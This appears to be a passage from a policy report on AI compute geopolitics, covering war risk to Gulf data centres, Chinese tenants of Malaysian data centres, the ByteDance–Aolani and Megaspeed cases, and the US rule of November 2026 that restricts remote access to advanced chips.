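Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, include the wait. Their model estimates the value of a hypothetical 100 MW site in ten countries, on these assumptions:

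- The site uses Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip. Each chip initially rents for $10 an hour, is busy 70% of the time and needs replacing after four years.
- The site operates for 12 years. The model then adds a final value of eight times average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.
- A large cloud company pays from its own cash and discounts future income by about 6% a year after inflation.
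- Revenue is the same in every country. The results average two cases, one in which the site waits for the grid and one in which it starts on its own gas-fired power.

On these assumptions, an American site is worth roughly $10 billion, and an Emirati one was worth 3.5% more before the war. In the model, project approval to first operation takes around 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States.

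The 22-month figure depends largely on Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE rather than on completed projects. GovAI noted that nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 MW or more in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate to low confidence in their timelines outside the United States.

They then add two war scenarios, which they call highly uncertain:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
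|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs other than computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, per year | 0.5% of capital spending | 1% of capital spending |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

Even the short war therefore takes the UAE from 3.5% ahead of the United States to 1.7% behind, a swing of about $520 million on a $10 billion site. A rough calculation suggests that much of this loss comes from delay. At a discount rate of 6%, income that arrives half a year late loses almost 3% of its present value, or nearly $300 million. In the model, a six-month delay at an American site costs $353 million.

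The other two costs are smaller than the cost of the delay. At the estimated price of Stargate UAE's first phase, 100 MW costs about $3.8 billion. About 30% of that goes on things other than computing equipment, so a 10% increase in that portion adds about $115 million. Annual insurance at 0.5% of the full price costs $19 million, or about $160 million over 12 years after discounting. All three costs total somewhat more than $520 million.

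The insurance assumption may understate costs in the Gulf. One estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the price of war cover after the war began at $5 million for every $100 million insured, or 5%. That is 19 times the earlier level and ten times the rate in the short-war scenario. Paying it every year on the whole site would cost an owner about $1.6 billion in present value, enough to rule out most projects. Prices that high may not last, and an owner could insure only part of the site. But the head of Constellation Energy, an American power company, wondered who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out.

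The scenarios also leave out a strike on a finished data centre. The developer of a delayed project can usually postpone buying chips, but an operator whose site is knocked offline has already paid for them, and they lose value while they sit idle. In the model, a full 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a six-month outage would cost about $1.2 billion in sales, even if every chip survived.

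The delays in the UAE so far are roughly in the range that the scenarios assume. The first part of Stargate UAE is a few months late and Khazna's site in Ajman is over a year late, though it isn't clear how much of either delay is due to the war. If Stargate UAE's first chips start running by March 2027, the project will have taken 22 months from its announcement, the same as the model's pre-war estimate.

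The comparison also depends on how quickly companies can build in the United States. In AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), Jesse Marks cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and argues that this opposition is pushing companies to look abroad. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay reduces an American site's value by about 5.5%. That reduction would put the UAE ahead again after a short war, but not after a prolonged one.

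Strong demand could outweigh all of this. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, more than either war scenario takes away. A company that urgently needs compute may accept the risk of building in Abu Dhabi if it can't get power sooner elsewhere.

### A liability or a closer alliance

Days before the war, Semafor called the Gulf's hope that AI investments would secure American protection "untested". American data centres did not deter Iran, and the IRGC gave their American ownership as its reason for attacking them. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making investment in such sites a "loyalty test" and then giving them a military use. Iran would probably have attacked the Gulf states anyway because of the US bases there, but it would have had less reason to choose data centres without the American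 connection.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues see a wider danger in concentrating compute in the Gulf. They point out that the United States spent heavily to bring chip production home from one geopolitical hotspot and argue that it should not now move AI data centres to another. They want the United States to keep working with the Gulf but spread most foreign compute among democratic allies.

The war also gave Washington and Abu Dhabi reasons to work together more closely. Washington granted the UAE favoured export status in July, partly as a reward for its wartime support. The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* argues that reliance on American chips, models and cloud services can bind the region together under American leadership. The war may strengthen the region's ties to the United States, since a country that has to protect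 its data centres from missiles will probably want American chips and American help with air defence.

But the Gulf states have also invested outside the United States. Just Security reports that Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated with Washington by early summer. It interprets MGX's investment in the Mistral data centre near Paris and Aramco's investment in the French quantum computing company Pasqal as attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese ecosystems.

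Both readings have merit. The war probably made Emirati compute more likely to serve the American side but less likely to be available when needed. Iran would have most reason to attack American data centres in the Gulf during a war in the region, which is also when the United States would most want them to work.

### How companies and investors responded

The UAE has responded by revising its plans for the 5 GW campus, originally a single site of 26 square kilometres, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Four of them said it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. The first phase would continue at the original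 site, with extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

A campus spread across several sites would be much harder to destroy. It could still serve customers well, because each site can run its own copies of a model. Large training runs would be harder, since they work best when the chips are close together. American officials would also have more buildings to inspect to find out where the chips were and who was using them.

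Amazon has said it remains committed to its customers in Bahrain and the UAE. It plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and has announced about $18 billion for Louisiana alone. It can therefore afford to rebuild in the Gulf, but it can also delay rebuilding and invest elsewhere.

Staffing problems may develop more slowly. Some developers in the Middle East have changed their rules on in-person work because of the danger, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The UAE depends heavily on foreign specialists, who can leave. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, while the equivalent share for Saudi Arabia is over half.

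New deals have still gone ahead, including Humain's expansion with Nvidia in October and Washington's chip agreement with Qatar in November. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, reported in November that a more immediate concern for Gulf governments was whether turmoil at Nvidia would slow Washington's approval of chip exports.

Most of the money announced for Gulf data centres is still uncommitted. In October, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) described the region's pipeline as "almost entirely at the design stage". Companies can still move or cancel most of these projects if Iran attacks again.

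## Malaysia: the Johor data centres and their Chinese tenants

Malaysia has cheap land and electricity and is far from Iran's missiles. Until November 2026, most companies there could also buy American AI chips without a US licence. American and Chinese technology companies have built or rented data centres in Johor, and industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's capacity serves Chinese customers. US law generally allowed Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad until mid-November 2026, when Washington restricted the practice (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

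### Why Johor grew

Singapore used to be the region's main location for data centres. In 2019 it stopped approving new ones because they used too much of its scarce land, water and electricity. It ended the moratorium in January 2022, but in 2024 it offered only 300 MW of new capacity "in the near term", according to The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, a Reuters story from September 2025. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL is building a single 605 MW data centre park, about twice that capacity.

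Companies that could not build in Singapore went to neighbouring Johor. The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* cites the head of a Malaysian technology association, who told the South China Morning Post that running a data centre in Malaysia costs about 30% less. Johor also has fast connections to Singapore's existing data centres, though these matter more for ordinary cloud services than for AI. By September 2025 Malaysia had more than two thirds of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets. Johor's chief minister put the state's share of Malaysia's operating capacity at 78.6%.

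American and Chinese companies both invested in Malaysian data centres, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google from the United States and Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei from China. ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, helped open a complex in Johor in 2022. A year earlier, the Chinese government had called on data centre operators, in a plan, to expand abroad, especially in countries that, like Malaysia, had joined its Belt and Road programme. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of Southeast Asia's appeal to its "professed geopolitical neutrality".

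Malaysia had an extra attraction for Chinese AI developers, who could use the best American chips there but could not import them into China.

Some of the Chinese operators have since loosened their formal ties to China. GDS, one of China's largest data centre companies, began running a large campus in Johor in about 2023. It then reduced its stake in the Singapore-based subsidiary that managed its foreign sites, and in January 2025 the subsidiary became an independent company called DayOne. DayOne's chief executive said the company had always planned the split because the two businesses operate under different regulations. A Johor official thought such rebranding was more likely a way to attract other customers during the trade conflict. Both explanations may be true, but new ownership does not alter which companies rent the servers.

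### How much is running

On 4 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That is more than the highest demand ever recorded for all of Peninsular Malaysia, about 21,500 MW in April 2026.

Most of those data centres are therefore unfinished or not yet started. Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026) gives the energy ministry's count of 36 operating data centres and 23 under construction. The power they draw is much smaller again.

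| Malaysian data centres | Power | Stage | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 117 | 23,500 MW maximum demand | Planned, under construction and operating | November 2026 |
| 23 projects | 3,800 MW maximum demand | Under construction | July 2026 |
| 36 data centres | 4,500 MW planned supply | Connected and operating, mostly not full | March 2026 |
| Industry estimate of total capacity | 1,400 MW | Probably running | November 2026 |
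| Electricity actually drawn | 1,054 MW | Running | March 2026 |

Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand* gives a figure of 1,054 MW, which is less than 5% of 23,500 MW and less than a quarter of what the 36 operating sites could draw. The 1,400 MW estimate comes from unnamed people in the industry.

Malaysia's data centres have filled more slowly than their owners and suppliers expected. In late 2024 the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), expected them to use 60 to 70% of their connected capacity by the end of that year, according to The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024). With 1,700 MW connected, that meant at least 1,000 MW, a level they did not reach until early 2026.

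The data centres' power draw has still grown very fast, from 248 MW in September 2024 to 710 MW a year later, according to Bernama's *UTILITIES SECTOR SET TO BENEFIT FROM MALAYSIA’S DATA CENTRE EXPANSION* (2026), and their consumption more than doubled in the year to March 2026.

Some of the gap between plans and use may be deliberate. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign up for far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, and accept a penalty if they never use it. This is one anonymous account, but it would help explain why Malaysia has more data centre demand on paper than its grid has ever supplied.

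The investment figures also suggest a smaller buildout. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. At the estimated price of Stargate UAE's first phase, $38 million per megawatt, this would pay for roughly 800 MW with chips included. If tenants bring their own chips, it could pay for about 2,600 MW of buildings and power equipment. Either would be a large addition for nine months, but far less than 23,500 MW.

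No public count exists of the AI chips in these buildings. If all 1,400 MW of capacity held Blackwells, at Humain's ratio of 2.3 kW per chip, Malaysia would have about 600,000 of them, or 1.5 million H100e. That is about as much as all of China had at the start of 2026. The real number must be much lower, because many of the servers store data or run shopping sites and video apps. Each tenth of the capacity filled with Blackwells would provide about 150,000 H100e, nearly as much as Helios in Texas.

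### Power, water and local opposition

Malaysia approves data centres according to how much electricity is available, and it plans to supply much more. The energy ministry expects data centres to use about 73,000 gigawatt-hours in 2035, an average draw of 8.4 GW. That would be 31% of the country's electricity, compared with 7% in 2026. Data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity, so the forecast implies that only about half of the 23,500 MW will be running in 2035.

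The grid may not be the main obstacle for approved projects. In October 2026 TNB promised to connect approved data centres within a year, according to The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid* (2026). In the Carnegie model, a 100 MW site in the UAE or the United States takes about two years from approval to first operation, so a one-year grid connection would rarely delay a project. Some developers are looking for their own supply anyway. DayOne and TNB's generation business are studying up to 1.5 GW of on-site power for a planned development in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, according to Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply*.

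Malaysia is warm all year, so its data centres cannot rely on cool outside air and need water for cooling. In 2024, Johor set up a committee to vet data centre applications. It initially rejected about 30% of them because the developers had not shown that they would use water and energy sustainably. The approval rate later rose as applicants learned what the committee wanted.

Local residents have also begun to object. *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes active protests in Johor and other states and advises developers to allow for them in their schedules. The firm's count, which is broader than the minister's, includes 187 operating or planned data centres, 76 of them in Johor.

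All these limits apply to both American and Chinese projects, so they slow the growth of Malaysian compute but do little to change who uses it.

### ByteDance's contract with Aolani

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was arranging to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia*. The B200 is a Blackwell chip, which the US government does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. ByteDance would rent the chips from Aolani Cloud, a company founded in Singapore in 2023.

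The plan was for 500 racks with 72 chips each, or 36,000 chips in total. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, or nearly $70,000 per chip including the rest of the rack. It would need about 83 MW of power and provide around 90,000 H100e of computing capacity. The plan involved slightly more chips than the 35,000 for which G42 waited six months in 2025, but it did not require Washington's permission.

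| Role | Who fills it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Aivres | Assembles servers around Nvidia's chips |
| Owner and operator | Aolani | Has a holding company in the Cayman Islands; its founding investors include K3 Ventures of Singapore |
| Tenant | ByteDance | Has rented H100s from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025 |
| Host | Malaysia | Does not require a licence to import AI chips |

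The table draws on Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* and The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

The arrangement seemed lawful because neither the sale nor the rental appeared to need a US licence. Aolani's holding company was in the Cayman Islands, so the headquarters rule did not seem to cover its purchase. ByteDance would only rent the chips, and it was not on the Entity List. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the rules are designed to let cloud companies operate in countries not under US controls.

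Tom's Hardware goes further and describes BIS as "on board", but cites no statement from the agency. The deal did not require a licence, so BIS had nothing to approve, and its silence is only weak evidence that officials liked the deal.

The legal case is weakest on financing. Aolani told the Wall Street Journal that it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, so the new cluster would cost 25 times as much as its existing hardware. The first payments had reportedly been made, but Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was funding the purchase. If ByteDance was paying years of rent in advance, it may have carried most of the financial risk while Aolani held the title. Aolani has said that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them. Ownership matters because a sale to ByteDance would have needed a licence that BIS would almost certainly have refused.

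ByteDance said it needed the compute for research outside China and for its customers abroad, according to the Wall Street Journal. This is plausible, since the company earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, and owns five of the world's 50 most popular AI consumer apps. But a trained model is a set of files that a company can copy to Beijing. The Online Citizen describes a common division of labour in which Chinese companies train models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and run them in China on domestic chips such as Huawei's. Even a modest Malaysian cluster can therefore improve the output of a much larger stock of Chinese chips.

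### Whether the plan went ahead

The guidance BIS issued on 31 May 2026 did not restrict rentals, so it did not block the plan. Aolani's announcements suggest that at least part of the expansion went ahead.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72* that Aolani was installing management software on GB200 NVL72 systems in July. ByteDance's cluster was to use the same type of rack. In a September press release, Aolani announced that it would install another 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of more than 48,000 (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026, *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia*). This implies that it already had about 26,000 chips installed or on order.

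Aolani must have had far fewer chips in March. At the new cluster's price per chip, $100 million would have bought about 1,400 chips, or perhaps two or three thousand older and cheaper H100s. Aolani therefore installed, or at least ordered, more than 20,000 chips in about six months. ByteDance is the obvious customer, but neither announcement names a tenant or a site. A large part of the 36,000-chip plan was probably under way by September, and ByteDance was probably using or waiting for those chips.

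The new 22,000 chips are a separate purchase. They are Blackwell Ultras, a later version of Blackwell, and more than 10,000 of them are for the Philippines, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *YCO Cloud and Aolani partner to deliver one of the first NVIDIA* (2026).

Nvidia's own rules may also have limited ByteDance's share. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). If ByteDance took 36,000 of Aolani's 48,000 chips, it would have 75%. Under a 49% cap, all of Aolani's Chinese customers together could use about 23,500. The cap may have started after the contract, or Nvidia may measure it by revenue rather than chips. But if it applies as written, Aolani must either give ByteDance less than it wanted or find many other customers. Its expansion into the Philippines,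 where it hopes to serve government bodies and local companies, would help it find them.

In October Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 MW in Malaysia from the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). It had committed to only about 80 MW there in 2026. Together, the 580 MW could power about 250,000 Blackwell GPUs, but the letters do not oblige anyone to build the capacity or buy the chips. Aolani also signed them a month before Washington changed the rules.

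### The engineers with the hard drives

An earlier case involved the same kind of use under a much less formal arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models back to China, according to the AFP story in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

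The trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It added that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under that law and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions".

In both cases the chips stayed in Malaysia and a Chinese company used them. The engineers' method was less convenient because each new dataset or finished model had to travel by plane. ByteDance would have continuous network access for as long as its contract lasted, so it could run thousands of experiments and serve customers from the same chips.

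The ByteDance arrangement was larger but easier for Washington to watch. Aolani is one of Nvidia's top-tier partners, Nvidia checks such companies before supplying them, and newspapers named the tenant. AFP's account does not name the engineers' company. BIS's 2025 guidance on AI training depended on what an exporter knew, and a seller can't know much about visiting engineers like these.

Smuggling requires someone to move the chips themselves, which happened in neither case. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips that had gone from Southeast Asian data centres to China. Malaysian law addressed this kind of leak first.

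### Chinese, American and local users

People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW serves the Chinese market. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero estimated from known owners and tenants that more than 45% of Malaysian capacity has links to China. Both figures are uncertain because Malaysia doesn't require operators to disclose their customers. The second also includes Chinese-linked owners, whose tenants may be from elsewhere.

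Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, puts the China-linked share across Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia at 32% when she counts only known links, and at 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

The rest is harder to divide. Joe Gao, an investor in Chinese AI businesses, told the South China Morning Post that Malaysia's own market had limited demand for such expensive computing. American cloud companies, which also serve customers elsewhere in the region, therefore probably use most of the capacity that Chinese tenants do not. If local and other users take between 10 and 20%, the split would look roughly like this:

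| User | Share of capacity | Part of 1.4 GW | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 45 to 50% | 630 to 700 MW | Industry estimate and Garcia Herrero |
| American cloud companies | 30 to 45% | 420 to 630 MW | What remains after the other two groups |
| Malaysian and other users | 10 to 20% | 140 to 280 MW | A guess, based on weak local demand |

Local ownership of a data centre is a poor guide to whether its users are local. YTL is a Malaysian company whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner, but it also hosts other companies' chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a tenant called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL site in Johor. American ownership can mislead too. Garcia Herrero finds that US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data centre operators, which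 sell space to any customer who will pay.

These are shares of electrical capacity, and the Chinese share of the AI chips could be higher, because Chinese companies can't legally put Blackwells in China, while American companies can put them almost anywhere and have no special reason to choose Johor. But Chinese companies also use Malaysian servers for the ordinary work of TikTok, the shopping site Lazada and similar services, which need fewer AI chips. The legal restriction probably matters more than this ordinary work in the newest buildings, since the head of PIKOM, the technology association, said in 2025 that Chinese firms were now mainly looking to invest in data centres for AI.

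Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by IFP that compute rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, and says two thirds of that rental demand goes to Southeast Asia. Together these figures suggest that Chinese companies get about 15% of their compute from Southeast Asia. Malaysia is building the most data centre capacity in the region, so it probably supplies most of this.

### What Malaysia regulates

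Malaysia has done more to stop AI chips from leaving the country than to control who uses them there. In early 2025 the United States pressed it to track every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips, and Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for every export, transfer or transit of high-performance American AI chips.

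The permit addressed smuggling, but a company could still import chips without a Malaysian licence and rent them to ByteDance. Enforcement is also difficult to judge from outside. In November 2026, sixteen months after the permit began, the trade ministry was working with customs to find out whether any imported chips had left the country and, if so, whether they had left legally.

Malaysia also promised to cooperate with American export controls in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which it signed with the United States in October 2025. It is uncertain how far that promise still binds Malaysia. In practice, it had not led to a duty to identify tenants, which Washington would need to find Chinese users.

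The government has kept close ties with Beijing. Malaysia is China's largest trading partner in Southeast Asia, and during Xi Jinping's visit in April 2025 the two countries promised to cooperate more on AI, 5G networks and data links. After the report about the engineers that June, China's foreign ministry said it opposed "coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China". Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has described the country's position in commercial terms: "Ours is a trading nation; we welcome investments."

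Malaysia's neutrality has mostly meant letting data centre operators choose their own customers. It has been profitable, with nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Banning Chinese tenants would have put about half the industry's business at risk, while openly defying Washington would have threatened the industry's supply of chips. The government could avoid both until November 2026, when the new American curbs arrived and the trade minister told operators to comply.

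## Megaspeed and the US curbs of November 2026

In November 2026 the US government acted against both ways Chinese companies were getting American AI chips through Southeast Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricted large rentals to Chinese tenants and required most local buyers in five countries to apply for licences. Four days later the Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had become Nvidia's largest customer in the region. US officials suspect it may have broken export controls, but nobody has proved that its chips went to China.

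### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed, which rents out AI compute, grew out of the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road sold the subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation in 2023, according to a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

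Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. G42's first approval, by comparison, covered 35,000 chips. More than half of Megaspeed's chips were Blackwells. If the rest were as fast as H100s, the total would be around 240,000 H100e, almost enough to fill the first two buildings of Stargate UAE.

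Most of the purchases apparently came in a six-week rush in the spring of 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Companies then still expected the AI Diffusion Rule to cap sales to Malaysia and Indonesia from 15 May, so an honest buyer would also have hurried to buy before that date.

Reuters later reviewed internal Megaspeed records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025. This total is a poor guide to how many chips changed hands. It combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so the same money could be counted more than once. It also includes about $300 million of cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia.

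The records are more useful for identifying Megaspeed's partners. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, appears often, in connection with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028. Another partner was a supplier linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) had already traced financing between Alibaba and Megaspeed.

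The deposits, like ByteDance's deal with Aolani, raise the question of whether a tenant that pays so much in advance is renting the chips or buying them. Buying them would have required a licence.

### Renting to Alibaba, and chips that may have left

Press coverage often conflates two separate suspicions about Megaspeed. The first is that it served Chinese tenants from Southeast Asia. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran chips for Alibaba at YTL's Johor site, according to the New York Times. YTL Power, the group's listed power and data centre company, denied helping China obtain the chips and said it follows Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). Even if the New York Times is right, the arrangement may have been legal at the time because the chips stayed in Johor.

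The other suspicion is that Megaspeed's chips physically went to China, which would be a crime. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to a summary on Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Some of the missing chips may have been in storage. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that American staff found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at a technology park in Johor. The chips could have been stored there until a building with enough power was ready, or until they could be sent to a buyer elsewhere.

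In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang. If the report is right, somebody probably broke the US ban on such sales. But a link between Huang and the building does not show that the chips came from Megaspeed's stock.

### The investigation and the denials

The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), issued in mid-November, traces the case from 2024, when Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation.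 Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no report of charges against Megaspeed by 24 November.

The departments published this timeline partly to rebut press reports that the case had stalled. The New York Times and Bloomberg had reported that Commerce stopped or handed over its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025, according to 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*. The departments say the Justice Department took over as a normal step after the inspection. Their statement gives no date for the handover, so it does not settle which account is right.

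Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told the Associated Press that Huang left on 30 August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). Alibaba has said that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal means to protect its reputation.

The case became front-page news because of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned in November over extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, and returned less than two weeks later. Press reports describe her as a suspected Chinese spy, but the Justice Department had not reached that conclusion by mid-November, and Beijing denies it.

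### The blacklisting

On 23 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List:

- in Singapore, Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata;
- in Malaysia, Speedmatrix and MSFusion;
- in Thailand, Megaspeed (Thailand);
- PT Megaspeed International, which BIS listed under Malaysia.

Malaysia's trade ministry replied that the last company is not in Malaysia. Tan reports that it is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. The mistake is small, but it suggests that the US government still did not fully understand the group after two years of investigation.

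Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything that falls under US export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS imposed the requirement because of a "significant risk" that the companies are or could become involved in diverting advanced chips, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). That is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. BIS did not find that diversion had occurred and did not name any chips or sites.

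The listing stops new supplies but does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has. Megaspeed's landlords may do more damage, because the chips cannot run without a building and power. On 3 December, Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that DayOne, the former subsidiary of China's GDS, had cut ties with Speedmatrix.

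### The November rule on remote access

Before November, a Chinese company could rent American chips abroad because BIS did not regard the rental as an export. BIS took that position on cloud computing in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule limits such rentals without entirely abandoning that position. BIS now controls the hardware that goes into data centres offering cloud computing, rather than the service itself.

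The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It filed the text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the next day, just as Donald Trump left on a trip that would take him to China. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

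The rule has two main parts. The first applies worldwide. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese tenants outright.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwells, so five standard Nvidia racks would exceed the limit. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia had 500 racks. The limit also applies to data centres that share their work over a network, which makes it harder to spread a large training run over many small sites.

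A middleman does not remove the need for a licence, because the rule covers compute that a data centre supplies indirectly. If Aolani rented chips to a Singaporean reseller and the reseller served ByteDance, ByteDance would still count as the final user. Exporters and data centres have to check who owns their customers. But a company needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the Chinese user, so the rule's effect depends largely on how thoroughly BIS expects the company to check.

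The curbs exempt commercial recommender systems, such as the software that selects videos for a TikTok user. The exemption could protect much of ByteDance's ordinary business in Johor, but it could also be difficult to police, since the same chips that run a recommender can also train a language model.

The second part of the rule applies to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Most companies there now need a licence for advanced chips, whoever their tenants are. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this part if the seller reports certain details. Both parts cover the chips that earlier controls targeted and the servers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

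| Location of the data centre | Local buyer, no large Chinese tenant | American buyer, no large Chinese tenant | Any buyer with a large Chinese tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Licence | No licence, subject to reporting | Licence |
| India | Generally no licence | Generally no licence | Licence |
| UAE | Licence, except for approved companies such as G42 | No licence for the eight approved companies | Licence |
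| Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Licence | Licence | Licence |

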